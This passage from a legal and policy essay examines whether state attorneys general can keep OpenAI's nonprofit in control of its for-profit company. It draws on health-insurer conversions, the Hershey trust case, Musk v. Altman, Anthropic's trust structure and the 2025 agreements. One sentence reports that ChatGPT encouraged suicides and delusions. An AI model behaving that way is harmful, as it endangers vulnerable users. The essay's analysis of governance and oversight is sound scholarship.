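| Queen of Angels, California (1977) | Charitable trust over a nonprofit corporation's assets | No | Appeal court ruled against the hospital |
| CareFirst, Maryland (2003) | Statute on conversions of nonprofit health entities | Yes | Commissioner refused; buyer gave up |
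| Premera, Washington (2004) | Insurance holding-company statutes | Yes | Commissioner refused; appeal court upheld him |
| Blue Cross, Kansas (2002) | Insurance holding-company statute | Yes | Commissioner refused; state Supreme Court upheld her |

WellPoint, a California insurer, eventually offered $1.37 billion in cash for CareFirst. The money would have gone to charitable foundations. Maryland law prohibited approval of the conversion unless the regulator found that it was in the public interest (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003). The law also required, among other things, that the public receive fair value for the charity's assets and that officers not profit from the deal except through pay for continued work.

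The commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal on 5 March 2003, after more than 100 hours of testimony. He found that planned retention bonuses broke the rule on payments to officers. He also reported that CareFirst's board had hardly discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean, and that outside advisers thought CareFirst could meet its capital needs. The price was also in doubt, because independent valuations ranged from $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to a Maryland General Assembly document. ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint gives up on CareFirst deal* (2003) reported that WellPoint gave up about a month later. The legislature put a five-year moratorium on any conversion.

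Premera's plan was closer to OpenAI's restructuring because it had no outside buyer. Premera was a nonprofit insurer in Washington and Alaska that wanted to raise money on the stock market. It proposed to become a for-profit company and give all the initial stock to two new foundations, which would have to sell their shares on a fixed schedule and spend the proceeds on public health. The company could issue more shares whenever it needed capital.

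Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, rejected Premera's plan to become a for-profit company in July 2004, and Alaska's regulator did the same ten days later, according to Consumer Reports' *Not in the Public Interest* (2013). Kreidler found that the first sale of new shares would significantly dilute the value of the foundations' stock, and that the limits on their control over that stock made the deal financially unfair to the public. *Premera v. Kreidler* (Van Deren, 2006) upheld his decision. Premera appealed to the state's Supreme Court but withdrew the appeal in 2007, according to Business Insurance's *Premera ends for-profit conversion effort* (2007).

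Kreidler relied on insurance statutes that require a regulator's approval before anyone takes control of an insurer, so the decision was not a victory for charity law. Washington had a conversion statute for hospitals but not for health insurers, and Van Deren declined to decide whether Premera was a charity. The insurance statutes require the commissioner to approve a deal unless he finds one of several specific problems, whereas Maryland's law prohibited approval unless the deal passed the public-interest test. Premera therefore lost even though it faced an easier legal test than CareFirst.

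The Kansas refusal has even less to do with charity law, because Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas stopped being a nonprofit in 1992, though Consumer Reports groups the refusal with Maryland's. When the insurer Anthem offered $190 million for the company, it was a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, refused the sale because she expected premiums to rise by at least 6 to 7 percent more than they would without it, and because Anthem planned to run the company with much smaller reserves. A trial court overturned her decision, but the Kansas Supreme Court restored it in *Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Kansas, Inc. v. Praeger* (2003). Anthem then dropped its bid, according to KFF Health News' *Kansas Supreme Court Upholds Ruling Blocking Sale of BlueCross BlueShield of Kansas*.

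The insurer's earlier history is more relevant to OpenAI, and it supports the opposite conclusion. When the company gave up its nonprofit status in 1992, it ended its charitable obligations with a single court-approved payment of about $75 million for charitable purposes. A state that sees its job as preserving the value of charitable assets may accept money in exchange for a charity's role in an enterprise. Premera's regulator also focused on whether the foundations would get full value. Neither case helps an attorney general argue that control of an AI company is worth more to the public than any sum of money.

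These statutes gave the regulators two advantages that an attorney general supervising a charity lacks. The companies could not close their deals without permission, so the regulators did not need an injunction to stop them. When the companies sued, the courts deferred to the regulators' judgment about the public interest. In an ordinary charity case, the attorney general has to bring the suit, and the court defers to the charity's board.

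Section 5914 of California's Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a health facility, or control of one, to a for-profit company. For other charities, section 5913 generally requires only 20 days' notice before a sale of substantially all their assets. Both sections apply to corporations formed in California, and the Foundation was formed elsewhere. The Maryland, Washington and Kansas statutes cover insurers or health organisations, so they would not apply to an AI company.

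A legislature could change this. Maryland's law would be a useful model because it covers more than sales. Its definition of an acquisition includes conversions, public stock offerings, and transfers of control or governance over a substantial part of a nonprofit's operations. A similar law for AI companies would cover most of the ways the Foundation could lose control, including some that involve no buyer. Until a state passes one, the nearest substitute is the 2025 agreements, which required OpenAI's consent.

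### Who else can enforce the purpose

Few people other than the attorney general can take a charity to court in California. Under the usual rule, which the California Supreme Court restated in *Holt*, a person who objects to the use of trust property needs a definite interest in it to sue. A member of the public has no such interest in OpenAI, even though its purpose is to benefit everyone.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the college argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court disagreed. According to LexPlug's summary, the court held that a minority of a charitable corporation's trustees may sue the majority to stop a breach of its charitable trust. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists who can bring such a case, including directors, officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney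 general permits to sue.

That list also applies to corporations formed in California, but a dissenting director of the Foundation could rely on the reasoning in *Holt*. Directors know what the board is doing, so they are well placed to enforce the charity's purpose. But a director is unlikely to sue, because the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's. A director who sued would be accusing colleagues of a breach of trust over decisions the director may have helped make.

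Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose as a co-founder and a donor who had given it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the organisation, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a money-making business, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense. He accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of aiding the breach. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

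The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jury found that any harm to him occurred before those dates. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

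The verdict was about when Musk should have sued. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the 2019 subsidiary or the later restructuring breached a charitable trust, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose.

It also does not bind the states, which have more time to sue. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. A claim about a breach in 2019 would therefore expire in 2029, and one about the October 2025 restructuring in 2035. An attorney general who accepted the restructuring would struggle to attack it without new facts, but a suit filed within the ten years would not fail for being late, as Musk's did.

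Musk said he would appeal *Musk v. Altman* to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. He would have to overcome the finding on timing before any court reached the question about charity law. International Business Times Australia describes an appeal in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

### Anthropic's trust

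Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks much like the OpenAI Foundation. It holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust keeps this power however many shares the company issues to others. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the trust kept its right to choose a majority of the board.

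The founders have a separate form of control. A company called Founder LLC holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include the election of the other three directors. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out all five classes of stock:

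| Class | Holder | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no economic rights |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of general votes; no economic rights |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters; no economic rights |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Economic stake; generally no votes |
| A | Public investors and others | Economic stake; one vote per share |

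Anthropic's Class N stock has nothing to do with OpenAI's stock of the same name.

Being a trust does not make Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a charity. Anthropic described it in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Delaware allows purpose trusts for aims that are not charitable. Accounts of the 2026 prospectus describe the trust as independent and its trustees as financially disinterested, but those features don't make it a charity either.

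A state could argue that a trust for the long-term benefit of humanity is a charity even if its founders don't call it one. That argument is untested, and it would achieve less here than at OpenAI even if it succeeded. The attorney general could insist that the trustees use their one share for the trust's purpose, but the founders' 50.1 percent would still not belong to a charity.

Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to a 2023 article on the arrangement by John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman. Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation are also hard for outsiders to enforce. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, shareholders of a listed company can sue over such duties only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

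Changing the trust does not require a court's permission. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees and the board could agree on most amendments, and that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as still letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The prospectus also provides for the possibility that the Class T stock will end or pass to a holder with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. If that happened, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The Foundation's directors could also surrender their special stock, but they would have to answer to two attorneys general.

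## What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI in 2025

Attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control without going to court. They spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's plans and negotiating over them. The outcome is good evidence of how much bargaining power a state has over a charity that needs to close a deal. But because no judge decided whether OpenAI had to keep the nonprofit in control, it settles none of the legal questions that the Hershey case left open. The agreements also let the Foundation give up control later, as long as it notifies the attorneys general first.

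### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

From 2019 until the restructuring, the nonprofit's board managed the for-profit business and could overrule it on anything. Investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit. In September 2024, news broke that Sam Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Attorney General Jennings opened her review on 9 October, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

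OpenAI published its plan that December. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in "health care, education, and science". This description of the nonprofit's work did not mention AI safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports that the nonprofit would get about $30 billion in shares, or 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit's only power over the business would have been its votes as a minority shareholder.

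The plan resembled Premera's, which would have given two foundations stock but little say over the insurer. OpenAI's plan would also have left the attorneys general little to supervise except the nonprofit's grants.

### Why OpenAI reversed its plan

In April 2025 one group of the plan's critics, made up of former OpenAI employees, academics and civic leaders, asked the attorneys general to stop the transfer of control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over how AGI is developed matters so much to the charity's purpose that removing it would pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose. The phrase closely follows the Delaware Supreme Court's wording in *Oberly v. Kirby*.

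A separate petition to Bonta from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked him to value the nonprofit's assets and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wanted the same. The coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, which moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations (CalMatters, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). This remedy would have paid the public for the company and ended the charity's control of it.

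Elon Musk asked California for "relator" status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing from that April. The refusal left Bonta in control of the state's claim, so he could still bargain over it.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a statement quoted by ProMarket, it said it had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both sides of the negotiation agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision, so they probably did, though Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time.

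OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid a fight with the states. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had already declined because of the existing structure, and that the money OpenAI had secured depended on changing it soon. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have been expensive if it delayed the restructuring past December. Hershey's bidders had put the trustees under similar time pressure in 2002.

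OpenAI also had some leverage. Its executives told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 15 May, described the new plan as neither a sale nor a conversion. Under the plan, only the nonprofit could appoint the company's directors, it could remove them at any time for any reason, and any sale or change of mission would need its consent. The lawyers rejected the comparison with health insurers and hospitals on the grounds that regulators in those cases had relied on statutes about health facilities. They declined to argue about the extent of the attorney general's authority, or whether California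 or Delaware law applied, because they thought those questions were not worth addressing while the two sides were cooperating. OpenAI therefore gave up its first plan without conceding that a state could have blocked it.

The new plan would still greatly weaken the directors' duty to the charity's mission. In a follow-up letter that May, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the 2019 structure put the mission first.

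In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement. They could treat product safety as a matter of charity law only because a charity controlled the product. OpenAI gave notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October, and both states accepted the transaction before the end of the month.

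Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, sees the whole outcome as political. Legal experts told him that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. He thinks two elected officials were never likely to hold one of the world's most powerful companies to that standard. But by settling, the attorneys general avoided the risk that a court would reject the experts' view of the law and weaken their authority over other charities.

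### What the agreements require

The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October.

The company's other shareholders can also remove directors. The certificate of incorporation allows this by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share counts and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. The other shareholders could use this power to remove a director they found too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

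Paragraph 7 lists what the company cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its certificate that states its mission
- agree to a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of the whole company
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock
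- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

These approval rights make it hard for the company to dilute the Foundation's control by issuing new voting stock. But the Foundation has these rights only while it holds the Class N stock. If its board gave up that stock, the Foundation would lose both the approval rights and the power to appoint directors.

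Paragraph 8 partly addresses the complaint about directors' duties. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in the company's public certificate. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had campaigned against the 2024 plan, thinks this gives shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock a better chance of suing the company if it puts profit ahead of safety. He said so in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview.

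Everything outside safety and security falls under the usual balancing rule for PBCs. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where commercial interests could override the mission. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, expected OpenAI to classify pricing, partnerships and even deployment schedules as ordinary business. The memorandum defines safety and security partly by what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, and OpenAI had still not published its own interpretation by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

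Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. A board resolution from September 2024 sets out the details of the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it.

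The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. When the restructuring closed, he was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. The committee's other three members therefore had to judge the safety of products made by a company they also helped run. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year to designate one more current director who would serve only on its own board.

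The memorandum also gives the state more information than it usually gets from a charity. Senior company managers must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

Jennings issued Delaware's statement of no objection on the condition that OpenAI keep commitments very similar to California's. Delaware gets the same 21 days' notice of major changes, but its list omits the promise about the location of OpenAI's headquarters that takes up the first paragraph of California's memorandum. Jennings also hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Her office describes her as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Even California's memorandum measures the duties of the Foundation's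 directors by Delaware law, which would help OpenAI if it ever argued in a California court that Delaware's more lenient standard applied.

### Notice without a veto

The main weakness of the agreements is that the memorandum does not require Bonta's consent if the Foundation's board decides to relinquish the Class N stock. Under the last sentence of paragraph 2, the decision whether to do so, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board" (the Foundation's board).

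Paragraph 19 instead requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change of mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N rights, or a move out of California. The list does not mention surrendering the stock. A surrender would probably count as a change of control, because the stock's main purpose is to let the Foundation appoint the board, but the memorandum does not define "change of control."

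If the Foundation sent a complete notice on 1 March 2027, it could give its consent on 22 March. In those three weeks, the attorney general would have to study the proposal, decide whether to oppose it and, if necessary, persuade a judge to stop it. Filing a lawsuit would not pause the three weeks, so California would need a court order like the injunction Pennsylvania's attorney general got in 2002, and it would have little time to get one. Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained his injunction 12 days after asking for it, but 23 days after he first went to court.

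Paragraph 20 softens the 21-day deadline. A notice must include all the material facts, and the 21 days do not begin until it does. The attorney general can also request more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A state that suspected the Foundation of withholding material facts could argue that the period had not started.

Finding a legal ground would be harder. If the Foundation gave the notice that paragraph 19 requires, the attorney general could not claim a breach of that paragraph. Paragraph 5 is more useful, because it requires the Foundation's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". The attorney general could argue that giving up control fails this test, and could add the *Queen of Angels* argument that a charity may not abandon its main purpose. OpenAI would reply that Bonta had agreed in paragraph 2 to leave this decision to the board.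 I think that reply would carry weight but should not be decisive, because a board can breach its duties in how it makes a decision that it has the power to make.

The table compares California's memorandum with the Pennsylvania statute that followed the Hershey case, as amended in 2004.

| | Pennsylvania's statute | California's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A transaction that would end the trust's voting control | The Foundation's consent to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of state |
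| Notice | 60 days before the deal closes | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Who must sue | The attorney general, within 30 days of notice | The attorney general, with no set deadline |
| Burden of proof | On the attorney general, who must show that the case is more likely than not | Not specified; ordinarily on the attorney general as the party suing |
| Grounds | The company does not need the sale to stay viable, and the sale would breach the trustees' investment duties or harm the charity's purpose | Not specified; a breach of the memorandum or of general charity law |

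California gets notice of more kinds of change than Pennsylvania does, including some in which the Foundation would keep its votes but lose some of its other rights. Pennsylvania's attorney general has much stronger powers after receiving notice, because a timely lawsuit holds up the sale. California's notice period runs before the Foundation consents. A large merger might take months to close after that, but a surrender of stock could take effect the same day the Foundation consents.

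Paragraphs 22 to 28 of the memorandum contain the enforcement terms. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. If it was not, he could challenge the restructuring. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties, so a judge would have to choose a remedy. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, but a future attorney general and OpenAI could agree to end it.

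Bonta reserved all his rights, and paragraph 23 reserves both sides' rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. OpenAI could therefore still dispute his authority over a future deal, but it would have to explain why it signed a document that describes the nonprofit as subject to his supervision under California's charity statute.

The memorandum is also weak because the Foundation is the only part of OpenAI that is a party to it. Many of the Foundation's promises concern what the company will do, and the Foundation can make the company keep them because it chooses the directors. If it gave up that power, California's contract would be with a charity that could no longer keep its promises. The state might still persuade a court to hold the company to the terms, but acting before the stock changed hands would be much safer.

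### Reactions to the deal

People who compared the result with the December 2024 plan mostly thought the states had done well. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed an agreement that kept a nonprofit in control and gave the company "the flexibility it needs to compete" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He noted that the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Not For Private Gain called the deal a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still said it went against OpenAI's charitable purpose.

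The nonprofit lost much of the power it had under the 2019 structure. It no longer manages the business, and its direct authority covers only safety and security. It also lost a special claim over AGI. OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach AGI, and OpenAI can sell AGI like any other product. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". He considers the deal better than the December plan, harder to defend when compared with the previous arrangement, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been.

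The financial terms drew the angriest criticism. The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps and received 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. The blogger Zvi estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion.

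Whether the Foundation lost money depends on how well OpenAI does. Zvi cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps would have limited investors to about $272 billion in total. The following comparison uses that figure and ignores the warrant and any share the nonprofit had in profits below the caps. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the old rules and would receive $78 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the old rules and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under both if OpenAI paid out about $368 billion. Zvi thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and money raised since then would push the break-even point even higher. The Foundation is better off if OpenAI is moderately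 successful, but it gave up most of its claim on the enormous profits that the caps were supposed to return to the public.

Both attorneys general hired financial advisers, according to 80,000 Hours, and paragraph 22 of California's memorandum relies on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But they were mainly interested in control, and Zvi was "reasonably happy" with the control provisions they got. He wrote that these provisions matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits if they last and the Foundation uses them wisely. He worries that a charity that has given up its financial rights will find it easier to give up its control as well. The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to want fast growth, and Not For Private Gain fears that this could bias the SSC when it decides whether to hold back a model.

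Another critic, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. That overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. But investors and employees forced it to take him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more hopeful, telling CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the SSC, but that the committee's value would depend on its members and how close they were to the company.

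Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff rejected the agreements, saying in a statement that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right that a settlement with two states does not make a transaction lawful, but the dismissal of Musk's case left open whether the attorneys general had accepted something the law forbids.

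## A public-safety purpose instead of beneficiaries

If the OpenAI Foundation's board decided to give up its special stock, an attorney general trying to stop it would probably have to show that losing control harms the charity's purpose. The third premise is that keeping control serves that purpose. Hershey gives it little support, because the trust held the chocolate company mainly for income and investors thought the company was worth much more without the trust in charge. The Foundation has a better reason to keep control, since it exists to influence the technology the company builds. But the value of that influence depends on how likely the board is to stop something dangerous, and a court has no reliable way to estimate that.

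### What Hershey's share price showed

Klick and Sitkoff used the 2002 auction as a natural experiment to test whether the trust was a good owner. They ran an event study, which separates a stock's reaction to news from the market's movement that day. The method assumes that share prices quickly reflect public news and that a stock's relationship with the market stays fairly stable over a few months.

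They estimated that relationship from the 100 trading days before the Wall Street Journal reported the trustees' plan:

expected return = λ + φ × market return

The market return is the day's percentage change in the S&P 500 index. φ measures how strongly Hershey's stock usually moved with the index, and λ is the stock's expected return on a day when the index is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, which is the part that overall market movement does not explain.

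| Date (2002) | News | Closing price, day before and same day | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Newspaper reports the plan to sell | $62.50 to $78.30 | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge issues the injunction | $75.60 to $72.51 | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Market learns that the trustees have dropped the sale | $73.81 to $65.00 | −0.2% | −11.8% |

In the months before the news, Hershey's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so the jump on 25 July was about 21 times that. The injunction had a smaller effect because it made a sale less likely without ruling it out, and the stock recovered about three points the next day.

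In a study of one company, a coincidence can look like an effect. Three other food companies (Cadbury Schweppes, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra) also had unusually good days on 25 July, which suggests that some other news lifted part of the industry. When Klick and Sitkoff allowed for those companies' returns, Hershey's abnormal return fell only to 22.6 percent. They also compared the three dates with 600 randomly chosen days from the surrounding years. The announcement and the cancellation still stood out clearly, but the drop on the day of the injunction was no longer statistically significant.

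Klick and Sitkoff converted the July jump into dollars by taking 25.5 percent of the company's $10.7 billion market value, which gave $2.7 billion for all shareholders. The trust's share was about $850 million, or 15 percent of its assets, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $760 million to $940 million. They describe this sum as an agency cost, meaning money lost because an asset's managers have too little reason to manage it well for those they serve.

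Both dollar figures look too high. The $10.7 billion is the company's value at the closing price after the jump, but the percentage gain applies to the price before it. At $62.50 a share, the company was worth about $8.5 billion, and 25.5 percent of that is about $2.2 billion. The trust's share would be nearly $700 million. That is still a large loss for a charity, and it excludes the benefit of no longer having most of its money in one stock.

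### Whether more money would have helped the children

A share price reflects what investors expect to receive, so whether a rise is evidence about a charity depends on why the price rose. Investors may have expected better managers, savings from a merger, a buyer who would overpay, or a company that would stop putting some other goal ahead of profit. Klick and Sitkoff concede that their data cannot distinguish these explanations, but reply that the trustees could have collected the money whichever one was true.

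That reply is convincing as far as the trust's finances go. Wrigley later offered $89 a share, 42 percent above the price before the news. Klick and Sitkoff are wary of using that bid to measure the loss to society, because Wrigley's managers may have been willing to overpay with their shareholders' money in order to run a larger company. But the school could have spent an overpayment as easily as any other income.

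It is less clear that the money would have reached any children. The school had about 1,700 pupils, so $850 million is $500,000 per pupil, on top of the billions the trust already had. Klick and Sitkoff themselves write that the extra sum would not have changed the school's ability to pay for its daily operations. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had grown enormously.

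They answer that a richer trust could have taught more children, if necessary by opening similar schools elsewhere with a court's permission. The deed gives local orphans preference but allows the school to take others from across the country. Judge Morgan's own 1999 ruling supports their argument. In refusing to let the trust pay for a research institute, he found that the Hersheys' main intention was to care for as many children as the income would permit. On that reading, a trust with a larger income must care for more children. The money would have been wasted only if the trustees had kept failing to expand.

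Share prices also don't measure effects on the town. A plant closure could raise profits and the share price while hundreds of families lost their wages. Klick and Sitkoff calculate that the trust's $850 million loss amounts to $67,000 per Hershey resident, or $62,000 per employee, and argue that paying the community directly would have been a cheaper way to help it. The trust probably couldn't have done so, because its deed says its income must be "exclusively devoted" to the school. But that clause also undermines the case for keeping control on the town's behalf.

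So the third premise probably fails for Hershey. A diversified fund could have given the school everything that control of the chocolate company did, and the fund would probably have been larger and safer. The workers and the town had the most to gain from continued control, but the charity did not exist to serve them.

### Control as part of OpenAI's purpose

Klick and Sitkoff list excessive caution as one drawback of the trust's control. Milton Hershey's immediate successor worried so much about the trust's exposure to cocoa prices that he rationed the company's products during the boom after the Second World War. He built silos for a huge reserve of beans and did not expand the factories. The company missed a chance to grow and still lacked the international reach of its rivals sixty years later.

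That kind of caution mostly costs a chocolate company money. But if a company's products could cause a disaster, a controlling owner who makes managers turn down profitable risks may be doing what the charity's purpose requires. Evidence that charity control lowers profits is therefore a strong argument against it at Hershey but a weak one at OpenAI.

The critics' open letter, Not for Private Gain (April 2025), makes the fullest case that control is part of OpenAI's purpose. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and several corporate-law professors. It begins by distinguishing between building AGI and making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew the same distinction in 2019 when he said that the true mission was "for AGI to go well for humanity". The OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles,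 says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others achieve that outcome.

On this account, the nonprofit builds AI because the organisation at the frontier has the most say over how the technology turns out. The Charter says policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But competing at the frontier creates a temptation to put investors first, so the founders made the nonprofit's frontier work legally subordinate to its mission, and the nonprofit's control keeps it so. If the nonprofit gave up control, it would lose both its influence over a leading AI company and its protection against the conflict of interest the company creates.

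The letter concludes that no price could compensate for the loss. A rich foundation could in principle buy influence over AI, but the letter argues that it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already has. It gives the example of a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to a company to fund other good causes. Even at a very high price, the sale would leave that charity unable to affect how nuclear technology was developed.

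The letter also relies on Hershey but overstates it, describing the case as finding that even a control premium would have been inadequate compensation for the trust. Morgan only raised that question, and no court answered it. The California cases the letter cites, *Holt* and *Queen of Angels*, fit better because neither decision depended on whether the new use of the charity's assets was worse.

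The letter's own evidence raises doubts about nonprofit control. To show that humanity should not simply trust OpenAI to win the race, the letter cites reports that the organisation rushed safety tests, broke a promise to give its safety team 20 percent of its computing power, and lobbied against regulation that it publicly supported. All of this happened while the nonprofit had full control. A footnote responds that the duty should be enforced rather than removed. That is a fair answer about what the attorneys general should do, but it leaves open how much good control does when nobody enforces the duty.

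### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered in December 2024 that the nonprofit could do more with money. OpenAI (2024) promised that its first restructuring plan would create "one of the best resourced non-profits in history" and multiply what donors had given many times over. It complained that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business. OpenAI later said it aimed to make the nonprofit "the largest and most effective nonprofit in history".

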